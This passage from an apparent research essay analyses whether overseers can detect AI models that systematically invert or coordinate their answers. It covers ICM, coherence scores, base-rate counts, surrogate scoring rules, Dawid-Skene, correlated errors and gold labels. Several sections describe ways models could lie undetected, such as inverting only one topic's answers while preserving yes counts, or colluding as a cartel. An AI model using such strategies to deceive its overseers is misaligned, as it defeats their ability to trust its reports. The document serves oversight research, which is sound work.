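At every model size, the ordinary labels were easier to predict than the same labels flipped, so a score like ICM's would be higher for the ordinary ones. The difference in log-probability was about 0.6 nats per label for the smallest model and about 0.3 for the largest. Even at 0.3 nats per label, the difference over a thousand labels is about 300 nats.

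Gao and Gao split each margin into the pull of the examples and the pull of the label words' usual meanings. Both grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. At 0.6 billion weights, the examples had a pull of 1.07 nats and the words 1.10, so the two nearly cancelled out. At 8 billion, the figures were 3.90 and 2.85. Larger models also have more attention heads (small components of the network) that suppress a label's usual meaning. The pull of the words, which ICM relies on as an anchor, therefore becomes weaker relative to the pull of the examples as models grow, at least up to the largest size tested.

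This affects the search as well as the score. After twelve exchanged labels, the largest model assigns a 74% probability to the next label also being exchanged. A search that adds the most likely label at each step would therefore tend to keep adding exchanged labels, even though the complete set of correct labels would score higher.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with all eight initial labels wrong, which would happen by chance in about one of every 256 runs with binary labels. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA, ICM still recovered with only a moderate loss of accuracy. However, a complete set of flipped labels would be a harder test, because eight wrong labels are fairly easy to outweigh.

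Other experiments give mixed results on how easily models accept exchanged labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight examples with exchanged labels. On two sets of film reviews, the model followed the exchanged labels 52% and 53% of the time, so the examples and the labels' usual meanings had roughly equal influence. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of up to 12 billion parameters cannot learn an inverted meaning from a few examples, and points out that none of their answers were both correct and in line with the exchanged labels. This would be true of any model, because the exchanged label is always wrong.

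In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), small models learned swapped labels from examples, with "non-hate" standing for "hate". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model also adopted swapped sentiment labels, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. ICM shows the model all the other labels in the set, so a set with every label swapped could supply those extra examples.

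Fine-tuning weakens the anchor further. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model struggled badly with swapped "yes" and "no" labels when it only saw examples in its prompt, and did much better after fine-tuning on them. Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning for the Claude assistant because the examples were too long to all fit in a prompt. Their procedure starts with the model's own labels for the whole dataset, then repeatedly trains on part of it and relabels the rest. The starting labels are therefore the right way round if the model is honest, but would be reversed if it already inverted its labels.

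### The pretrained model as a prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains methods like ICM in terms of probability. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1).

By the chain rule, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. Coherence therefore also measures how well the set compresses. A set with a coherence of −100 takes about 100 bits to describe to someone who has the same model. Mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones.

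Suppose a pretrained model is an ideal reader that initially assigns 1,000 times more probability to a writer using "true" and "false" in the ordinary way than to a writer swapping them. Given which usage applies, it predicts each label with 80% confidence. The correct labels then fit the ordinary usage as well as the fully reversed labels fit the swapped one, so their coherence differs only by the initial odds, about 10 bits, whether the set has a hundred labels or a million.

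For this reader, mutual predictability would hardly distinguish the two sets. Twelve mirrored labels are about 17 million times more likely under the inverted reading, which outweighs the initial odds of 1,000 to one. The reader would then predict the next mirrored label as confidently as it would normally predict a right one. The models Gao and Gao tested were less flexible, since the ordinary meanings still affected their predictions after twelve swapped labels. ICM's preference for the right set depends on this inflexibility.

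The 10 bits come from the model's training text, which contains many sentences in which people correctly call claims true or false. The joint probability of the training text and the new answers is the probability of the text multiplied by the probability of the answers given the text. Since the training text is fixed, the most coherent answers are those that best continue it. In this sense the pipeline is semi-supervised, even though the last stage uses no labels.

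The paper's accuracy guarantee also depends on labels. With N randomly chosen gold labels, the accuracy of a label set on all questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

with probability 1 − δ. For a set that takes 100 bits to describe, 10,000 gold labels and 95% confidence give a margin of about 10 percentage points. With 100 gold labels, the margin is over 100 points and guarantees nothing. A mirrored set that takes 10 bits more has almost the same margin, so it is the low accuracy on the gold labels that gives it away.

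The paper uses results of this kind to prove that the best prior for a certain worst-case bound is the one closest to the process that produces the true answers. It then argues that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. The paper notes that a method with the best bound need not be the most accurate in practice. It only conjectures, based on a heuristic argument, that maximizing coherence alone amounts to training on labels with a penalty for complexity.

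Its experiments also show that higher coherence can reduce accuracy. A one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems based on its other answers. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round required the correct answers. In early trials, some runs settled on answers that were coherent but poor, so the researchers drew half of each new sample from the model's original predictions.

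### Simpler methods

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, methods that use less compute than ICM should be able to elicit it. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) tested several such methods.

Even random labels help, because they show the model the form of the task. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the accuracy with gold-labeled examples. Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on GSM8K topped out at about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with gold labels. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, improved on the random labels after two rounds.

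Removing contradictions also helped. If a problem had several solutions with different answers, the model could mark only its most confident choice as true. Fine-tuning on these labels almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the correct labels. As in Wen and colleagues' work, the rule uses the correct answers to decide which responses to a question must have the same label. That leaves two possible label sets for each question, the correct one and one with every label flipped. If the model correctly labels one obviously false response, the rule determines the labels of all the others. ICM's high score on this dataset may partly reflect this leak.

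The researchers had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. The lower figure is close to chance, whereas inverting the labels at their peak accuracy would have given about 25%. An overseer without gold labels would not have known when to stop. ICM also took hours on four processors to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

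With over ten times as many training examples, accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve or collapsed to between 50% and 55%.

All these tests took place under favourable conditions. The datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had an objective answer, and no other feature stood out to the model more than truth did.

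### Where pretraining does not point to the truth

The anchor fails completely if the model learned nothing in pretraining about the concept the overseer wants. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun.

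The anchor can also lead to the wrong concept if the model can predict another concept's labels more easily. Suppose the prompt makes "true" 1,000 times more likely to mean factually correct than politically left-wing, an advantage of about 10 bits. If the model can predict each political label with 90% confidence but each factual one with only 70%, every statement adds log₂(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.36 bits in favour of the political reading. The political reading therefore overtakes the factual one after 28 statements, and its lead grows with each additional statement.

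The political sorting of public statements in Canavan and colleagues' stress tests fits this pattern. They did not test ICM, but they tested bootstrapping, which gives similar accuracy. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in comments from news sites, most methods followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Less prominent features had less effect. In mathematics solutions, extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense changed it by less than 2.

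Unbalanced data cause another problem, because giving every example the same label is then nearly correct. Canavan and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method achieved an AUROC above 0.75. On mathematics, two kinds of unsupervised probe did significantly worse when every training solution was correct. They did as well as before, or better, when every solution was wrong, which the researchers had not expected.

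Some questions have no correct answer for the labels to match. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, hoping that the methods would be confident only about the mathematics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean that the two kinds of claim had the same distribution of scores. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The paper also reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies ICM to moral judgements, where a similar drift would be hard to detect because people disagree about the right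 labels.

A reply in the online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper describes a harder case, in which a model can predict what people want to hear but its own best estimate of the truth is different. "What people would accept as true" is a coherent concept, and pretraining text contains plenty of evidence about it. Labels based on this concept match the truth on most questions, so a few easy test questions would not reveal whether the model had used it instead of truth.

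## Known base rates and other asymmetries as anchors

In ICM, the pretrained model supplies knowledge about what "true" and "false" mean. An overseer may instead know something about the answers, such as that most of them are yes. This knowledge can separate honest reports from relabelled ones only if every false relabelling would contradict it. If the overseer knows that 70% of the correct answers are yes, this works as an anchor because swapping yes and no would make only 30% of the reported answers yes. Knowing that half are yes wouldn't help, because the swap would leave that share unchanged.

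### Counting the yeses

Suppose the overseer knows that 70% of the true answers are yes. A model that is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, answers yes on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions. If it inverts its answers, it answers yes on 38%. The overseer can therefore treat the model as honest if it answers yes more than half the time.

Chance can still put the count on the wrong side of one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

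e^(−2nd²),

where n is the number of independent questions and d is the distance between the expected share of yeses and one half. Here d is 0.12, so the bound falls to 1% at about 160 questions. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation gives about 90. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| True answers that are yes | Yeses from an honest model | Yeses from an inverting model | Questions needed for at most 1% error (Hoeffding) |
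|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 26% | 40 |
| 70% | 62% | 38% | 160 |
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 640 |
| 55% | 53% | 47% | 2,560 |
| 51% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 64,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The overseer doesn't need to know the correct answer to any single question, but the base rate has to hold for the questions the model receives. If the correct answer is yes for only 30% of questions from a new source and the overseer still assumes 70%, the overseer will conclude from the count of yeses that an honest model is lying. More questions will only make the overseer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

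The count can also fail if the model makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose an honest but cautious model says yes to 60% of the questions where yes is right and 5% of those where it is wrong. If yes is right for 70% of the questions, the model says yes 43.5% of the time, and the overseer wrongly concludes that it is inverting its answers.

An overseer who knows about such a lopsided pattern can use it as an anchor, even at a base rate of 50%. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions whose true answer is yes and 90% of those whose true answer is no. It will say yes 40% of the time if it is honest and 60% if it inverts its answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a systematic bias towards yes in the text outputs of language models, but this bias may not help the overseer detect inversion. If it attaches to the word "yes" and not to the model's conclusions, an inverting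 model will overuse the word too.

With four possible answers, the known shares can rule out every false relabelling only if all four shares differ. If A is right 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each, six of the 24 relabellings fit equally well, because swapping B, C and D among themselves leaves the shares unchanged. If all four are equally common, as on many exams, all 24 fit.

An overseer can sometimes create a useful base rate through the choice of question. For example, the overseer can take multiple-choice questions with four options, exactly one of them right, and ask the model whether a randomly chosen option is the right one. The true answer is yes 25% of the time, which the overseer knows without looking up any answers. An honest model that is right 80% of the time says yes to 35% of these questions, and one that inverts its answers says yes to 65%, so just over 100 questions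 are enough to tell them apart.

### Lies that keep the count

A reporter that knows the base rate can lie without changing how often it says yes. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are about finance, and the true answer is yes for 25 of those and for 45 of the rest. Two models invert all their answers about finance and are honest about everything else. Half of their finance answers are yes either way, so each model still says yes to 62 questions on average. Because both invert the same answers, they also still agree on 68 questions on average. But each is right on only 10 finance questions and 40 others, or 50 in all.

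Knowing the base rate for each topic would not help the overseer, because the rate for finance is one half and stays one half when the models swap the labels. Their relabelling is therefore consistent with everything the overseer knows.

A model acting alone can also misreport without changing its total number of yes reports. If it receives 62 yes signals and 38 no signals, it can report yes for all 38 noes and no for 38 of the yeses. It still reports yes 62 times, but it is right on only about 39 questions. A mutual-information reward would penalize this, because both signals now sometimes lead to the same report. It would not penalize the shared lie about finance, which also keeps the number of yes reports the same.

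### Surrogate scoring rules

An overseer can also build knowledge of the base rate into the reward itself. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, treat a peer's report as a faulty copy of the correct answer and correct the score for its faults. Let e⁺ be the probability that the peer says no when the truth is yes, and e⁻ the probability that it says yes when the truth is no. Let S(q,1) and S(q,0) be the scores that report q would earn if the true answer were yes or no. When the peer says yes, the reporter receives

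[(1 − e⁻)S(q,1) − e⁺S(q,0)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻).

When the peer says no, the formula is the same with yes and no swapped throughout. Averaged over the peer's errors, the reward equals the score the overseer would have given if it had known the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for probability forecasts, but a simpler score shows how it works. Let S be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the peer be right 80% of the time. A report then earns 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 if it matches the peer's and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 if it doesn't. An honest model that is also right 80% of the time matches the peer on 68% of questions and averages 0.80, its accuracy. If it inverts every answer, it averages 0.20.

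Suppose the peers invert their answers and the overseer knows it. Both error rates are 0.8, so the denominator is −0.6, and the rewards for matching and not matching swap. An honest model disagrees with these peers on 68% of questions but still earns 0.80 on average. Joint inversion is therefore no longer an equilibrium, because any model that becomes honest earns more, whereas under an agreement reward the first to do so would earn less.

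The overseer has to get the error rates from somewhere. Liu and colleagues estimate them from three frequencies: how often one randomly chosen reporter says yes (α), how often two both say yes (β), and how often three all do (γ). If p is the share of true yeses,

α = p(1 − e⁺) + (1 − p)e⁻

β = p(1 − e⁺)² + (1 − p)(e⁻)²

γ = p(1 − e⁺)³ + (1 − p)(e⁻)³.

With honest models and a true answer of yes to 70% of the questions, the frequencies are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.361. Solving the equations divides the questions into two groups. Reporters say yes to 80% of the first group, which contains 70% of the questions, and to 20% of the second, which contains the other 30%.

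The equations don't determine which group contains the true yeses. If 30% of the true answers were yes and every model inverted its answers, all three frequencies would be the same. Liu and colleagues prove that matching four or more reports adds no information.

To tell whether the models are honest or inverted, the overseer only needs to know whether true yeses are more common than true noes. If they are, the larger group contains the true yeses, and these models are honest because they answer yes to most of it. If every model had inverted, the frequencies would have been 0.38, 0.22 and 0.159, and reporters would have answered yes to only 20% of the larger group. The overseer would then have set both error rates to 0.8. The method also correctly classifies as honest the cautious model that failed the simple count, because that model answers yes to 60% of the larger group and 5% of the smaller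 one.

A single bit is easy to obtain, but the method depends on several other assumptions. The base rate can't be exactly one half, and near one half the overseer needs many questions to see which group is larger. Payments also become noisier as the peers get closer to guessing. The correction multiplies the variance by about 36 times as much when error rates are 45% as when they are 20%.

Two more assumptions matter for language models: signals must be independent given the truth, and each reporter must follow one rule on all questions. A model that lies only about finance violates the second assumption. Two copies of one model also share a great deal of side information that lets them coordinate. When reporters share such information, according to Liu and colleagues, no mechanism can guarantee truthful reports without access to the correct answers.

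The method was tested on 14 sets of human forecasts and judgements with known outcomes. For the two most common accuracy scores, the label-free and outcome-based versions had a correlation above 0.8 across individual forecasters on nine of the 14 sets. The best of four rival methods reached this level on at most six sets, and the determinant reward on at most two. In every set, the majority vote was right on more than half of the questions. The tests therefore show that the estimates work with ordinary forecasters, but not whether the extra bit can detect joint inversion, because no set contained a case of it.

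The earlier *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) replaces most of the peers with a classifier. The classifier learns from the reports and from features of each question, and its prediction serves as the reference answer, so most questions need only one reporter. The overseer knows the base rates and assumes that reporters' signals are better than chance. Liu and Chen show that these two conditions remove the equilibrium in which everybody relabels.

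Kong and Schoenebeck mention another kind of side information, a restricted set of candidate predictors that contains the right one and none of its rivals. A set of linear probes wouldn't qualify, because it includes an inverted version of every probe.

### Assuming that reporters beat chance

Often the overseer doesn't know the base rate either. The usual substitute is to assume that the reporters are right more often than not.

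The standard model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate patients' true responses from several recorded answers. Its key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that reporters' answers are independent given the truth. In a common procedure, the overseer starts with the majority answers, estimates each reporter's error rates against them, uses those rates to reweight the votes, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

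Starting from the majority answers already favours one labelling. If the overseer started from their opposites, the procedure could settle on the mirror image, with every answer and every error rate reversed, and this would fit the reports equally well. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers use to exclude the mirror image:

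- Every reporter is right at least half the time.
- The reporters' average accuracy is at least one half.
- One particular reporter is right at least half the time.

The third is the easiest for an overseer with one trusted reporter, because that reporter only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

A method from Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, makes the ambiguity easy to see. They code yes as +1 and no as −1 and calculate the covariance between each pair of reporters, which is positive if the two tend to agree. For independent errors, it equals

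(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²),

where πᵢ is reporter i's accuracy, averaged over true yeses and true noes, and b is the share of true yeses minus the share of true noes.

Take three models that are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time on balanced questions. Their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the covariances are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. To recover the first model's accuracy, the overseer multiplies its two covariances and divides by the third:

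0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

This equals (2π − 1)², so 2π − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The models' accuracies are therefore either 90%, 80% and 60%, or 10%, 20% and 40%. Knowing that yes is more common doesn't help with this calculation, because b appears only as a square.

The covariances show which models disagree. If only the third model inverts, its covariances with the other two turn negative. Parisi and colleagues then choose the sign by assuming that most models beat chance. In a group of five where three models invert, that rule would label the three inverters honest and the two honest models inverters.

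*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows that yes/no answers from three independent reporters determine the base rate and every error rate, up to a swap of the labels, as long as none of the reporters is guessing. Two reporters are too few, because different combinations of accuracies can produce the same table of answers. If there are four possible true answers and the reporters can still say only yes or no, the paper's general formula requires five reporters. The four labels can then still be assigned in 24 ways, and adding more reporters doesn't reduce that number.

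Allman and colleagues consider this "largely enough for practical use", and for many statistical purposes it is. For example, a biologist who sorts bacteria into unnamed groups can name each group after looking at a few of its members. But an overseer who worked out the true answers to a few questions would be using gold labels.

The assumption that reporters beat chance is about their reports, not their private signals. Tests of ability can give an overseer good evidence that a model's signals are right 80% of the time, but if the model inverts those signals, its reports are right only 20% of the time. Assuming that most reports are better than chance therefore means assuming that most reporters aren't inverting. Pretraining makes this assumption reasonable for an ordinary model, but the statistical method depends on it and can't test it.

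### When models share their errors

Both surrogate scoring rules and the Dawid-Skene model require errors to be independent given the truth. Suppose three models share the same belief on each question, that belief is right 70% of the time, and each model reports it with a 5% random error rate. Each model is then right on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the questions. But the covariance calculation puts their accuracy at 95%, because the shared belief is the hidden variable that best explains why the reports agree. Three independent models with 95% accuracy could produce the same reports.

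Recent measurements show that current models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared the verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

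k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 2.18 for k = 9 judges. Even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction and the human majority didn't. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent votes.

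Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy, but neither can supply information that the judges lack. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges were independent, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

Models also make correlated errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, but this applies to human forecasters too.

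Choosing models from different developers has limited benefit. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than whether the models came from the same family.

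The overseer also can't use agreement to check whether models are independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because they have seen the same benchmark, or because they learned the same habits in training.

Covariances between reports sometimes reveal more than agreement does. Parisi and colleagues consider a cartel, a group of reporters who all give the same false set of answers while the rest honestly try to find the truth. The reports then depend on two hidden variables, so the covariance matrix has rank two instead of one. Their method resists a small cartel better than majority voting does. But the rank doesn't show which variable is the truth, so the overseer still has to assume that the honest group is the stronger one. The rank also stays at one if the cartel's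 answers are the exact opposite of the truth, since a single hidden variable, with its sign flipped for the cartel, then explains the covariances. If every reporter has the same false beliefs, there is again only one hidden variable, and the covariances can't expose the error.

Shared errors and inversion thus break different assumptions. Moderate shared errors make the overseer overconfident, but they don't invert the labels as long as the shared beliefs are right more often than not. The simple count of yeses uses one model at a time, so it requires independent questions but not independent models. If 160 questions depend on the same few facts, they provide much less evidence than the bound assumes.

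### Why thirty letters can break a cipher

Puzzle solvers routinely undo a relabelling much larger than a swap of yes and no. A simple substitution cipher consistently replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits of information. Yet a reader who knows only that the message is in English can usually recover it from about 30 letters of ciphertext, without seeing any of the original.

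Claude Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, explained why. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy. Most keys turn a coded message into gibberish, and each further letter rules out more of them. The key becomes unique at roughly

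88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Shannon's own estimates were slightly different. His introduction gives about 30 letters, but uses a value of about 20 for log₁₀ 26!. In its edition of an earlier version of the paper, the IACR, an association of cryptologists, corrects that logarithm to about 27. With Shannon's lower figure for redundancy, the simple formula would then give 38 letters. A fuller calculation in the paper, which accounts for short messages not using the whole alphabet, gives 27 letters. He reports that experiments put the true figure between 20 and 30.

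The same paper contains the yes/no problem. Shannon considers a language with two letters, chosen independently with fixed probabilities, and a cipher that either leaves them alone or swaps them. If an honest model says yes 62% of the time and the overseer initially thinks honesty and inversion equally likely, the odds in favour of honesty after a set of reports are

(0.62 / 0.38)^(yeses − noes).

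Ten more yeses than noes give odds of about 134 to 1, and 62 yeses out of 100 give about 127,000 to 1. The key is only one bit, but each answer has 0.042 bits of redundancy, about 1/76 as much as a letter of English. By the same rough formula, the key becomes unique at around 24 answers, although the overseer would still be wrong about one time in nine then. If yes and no are equally common, the redundancy is zero and no number of answers reveals the key.

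Shannon proves the general rule behind both cases. A codebreaker learns nothing about the key from intercepted text exactly when encoding a message with one key and decoding it with any other leaves the probabilities of all messages unchanged. If all letters are equally likely and independent, a substitution cipher meets this condition, and a codebreaker learns no more about the key from a million letters than from one. This is the exact form of the principle for anchors, where the relabelling is the key and the private signals are the message.

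English fails the condition in many ways. E is common and Z is rare, U follows Q, and some strings of letters make words while most do not. No rearrangement of the alphabet turns English into something that still looks like English. Yes-or-no answers, by contrast, allow only one swap, and if the answers are independent, the only statistical property it can change is the share of yeses.

Asking models to write full sentences doesn't by itself help the overseer detect systematic lies. The redundancy of English helps a reader work out which letters and words were intended, but a lie in fluent English leaves those intact. "The company's debts are rising" and "The company's debts are falling" are equally good English. To detect that a model has swapped one for the other, the overseer needs redundancy in the facts, such as knowing that some claims are more likely than others or that claims constrain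 one another in a way that inversion would violate.

Shannon also explains that almost any simple cipher resists analysis if the redundancy is first removed from the message. Designers of yes/no tests often remove redundancy by accident. They balance the true answers so that a model can't score well by always saying yes, but this also removes the base rate that would have exposed a model that inverts its answers. An overseer can restore some of the imbalance by mixing in questions whose true answers are mostly yes, but this helps only if the model can't tell them from the rest. Otherwise, it can answer the added questions honestly and invert the others.

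## How many gold labels restore a guarantee

An overseer without a useful base rate can use a few gold labels instead. The number needed depends on how many kinds of misreporting the overseer has to rule out. If the models either report honestly or invert every answer, the overseer needs only one bit of information. If they apply one fixed relabelling to questions with k possible answers, there are k! candidates, so the overseer needs log₂ k! bits, which is about 4.6 for four answers and 21.8 for ten. If the models can decide separately whether to invert each yes/no question, every question adds another bit.

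### Finding out which way the answers point

Suppose the overseer has a finished set of reports from one model in the running example, and knows that the model either reported honestly throughout or inverted every report. The overseer checks n questions against gold labels. If most of the checked reports are right, the overseer accepts all the reports, and otherwise reverses them all.

This goes wrong if an honest model happens to be wrong on most of the checked questions, or an inverting model happens to be right on most of them. For odd n, the chance of either is

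Σ C(n, j) 0.2ʲ 0.8ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs over every j above n/2. The table also shows the result for a weaker model, whose private signal is right only 60% of the time.

| Gold labels | Chance of choosing the wrong direction, 80% accuracy | Chance of choosing the wrong direction, 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

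The weaker model would need about 130 labels to reduce the risk to 1%. Gold labels are therefore most effective with a model that knows the answers but misreports them.

The overseer can choose which questions to check after seeing the model's reports. With four possible answers and perfect signals, three labels would be enough: one for a question the model answered A, one for B and one for C. The meaning of D would follow by elimination. If the signals are right 80% of the time and the four answers are equally common, checking 11 questions for each of these three reports, or 33 in total, gives the right relabelling with a probability of at least 96%.

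A model might instead choose separately between honesty and inversion for each of ten topics. Eleven labels per topic would leave an 11% chance of misreading at least one topic, and 21 per topic would reduce that to 1%. The overseer would also have to know the boundaries between topics.

If the model can invert its answers to any set of questions, a gold label for one question doesn't show whether its other answers are inverted. The overseer would need a gold label for every question, and would then have no use for the reports.

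### The exponential value of a label

In the 1990s, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover worked out how much labelled and unlabelled examples each contribute to a classifier. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, summarize their result. The examples come from two groups. The classifier's designer knows what each group looks like, but not which group belongs to which class or how large the groups are. With u unlabelled and l labelled examples, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by roughly

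O(1/u) + e^(−Dl), where D = −ln[ 2√(η(1 − η)) Σ √(p₁(x)p₂(x)) ].

Here η is the share of examples in the first group, and p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities of observing x in each group.

In the running example, x is a report of yes or no. One group contains the questions whose true answer is yes, and the other contains those whose true answer is no. The groups are equally large, so the factor 2√(η(1 − η)) is 1. The sum is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so e^(−D) is 0.8. In the long run, each label cuts the chance of naming the groups the wrong way round by about a fifth. For the model with 60% accuracy, e^(−D) is 0.98, so each label cuts that chance by only about 2%.

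Making the first term a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as many unlabelled examples, while shrinking the second by the same factor takes about 21 more labels, however many the overseer already has.

The result depends on having the right groups. Sinha and Belkin found that if the assumed groups differ slightly from the real ones, the error falls exponentially only until its distance from the minimum is about the size of that difference. After that it falls in proportion to 1/√l, and beyond a certain point more unlabelled examples don't help.

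A label-free method that sorts public statements by political leaning has a much larger mismatch with the truth. If left-wing statements in the dataset were true 55% of the time and right-wing ones 45% of the time, gold labels would lead the overseer to call the left-wing group true and the right-wing group false. That is better than the reverse, but the resulting labels would be right only 55% of the time.

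### One verified record

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a game in which a single gold label can show whether a source has started lying. A player repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays a point, and the source reports what each choice paid. After the fourth round, the reports may reverse, so the option that had been paying now seems to pay nothing. Either the payouts have swapped or the source has started reporting the opposite of every result. All later reports fit both explanations equally well, as the reports did in the mostly-yes and mostly-no worlds of Kong and Schoenebeck's proof.

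The game simplifies a problem that Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2017. They proved that if a learner's reward signal may be corrupted, and nothing is known about how, no strategy does better than guessing. To fix this, they gave the learner richer data about the signal.

In the game, a gold label is a verified record of what one round actually paid and what the source reported. Under the rules, a source that starts lying lies in every later round, so one match shows that the source is honest and one mismatch shows that it is lying. If the source could choose which rounds to lie about, a record would show only whether the source lied in the round it covers.

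Nik Khah then gave the record to three language models and asked whether the source was honest. They had to reply with a single letter, without any written reasoning. The table shows how often they were right.

| What happened | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts unchanged, source honest | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Payouts swapped, source honest | 76% | 42% | 52% |
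| Payouts unchanged, source lying | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Payouts swapped, source lying | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models recognized nearly every lying source but often accused an honest one, even when nothing had changed. They could understand the question in that situation, because they scored between 96% and 100% when the prompt stated what had happened. The results for honest sources with swapped payouts are less clear, because the two larger models made more mistakes there even when told what had happened.

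Irrelevant details also affected the models' verdicts. The Qwen models cleared an honest source less often when the record described the sixth round instead of the fifth, and the Llama model's verdict depended on which letter stood for "honest".

These older models answered without reasoning, so current ones may well do better. But the experiment shows that a gold label can be sufficient in principle and still lead to the wrong conclusion. An overseer who asked the larger Qwen model whether to reverse the reports would have reversed many honest ones. A line of code comparing the two numbers in the record would have given the right answer every time.

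### Changing what the models report

Choosing how to read finished reports doesn't change the models. An overseer who discovers that two models invert every answer can reverse their answers and be right on 80 questions in 100, but the models will still mislead anyone who doesn't know to do this. Further training may also change the rule they follow. To make honesty earn more reward than lying, the overseer has to include the gold labels in the reward.

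Suppose the reward is a weighted average of agreement with a peer and accuracy on gold labels:

R = (1 − e) × agreement + e × accuracy.

Two honest models agree on 68% of questions, as do two inverting models, but each honest model is right on 80% and each inverting model on only 20%. If accuracy has weight e in the reward, the honest models therefore earn 0.6e more than the inverting ones, so any positive weight breaks the tie.

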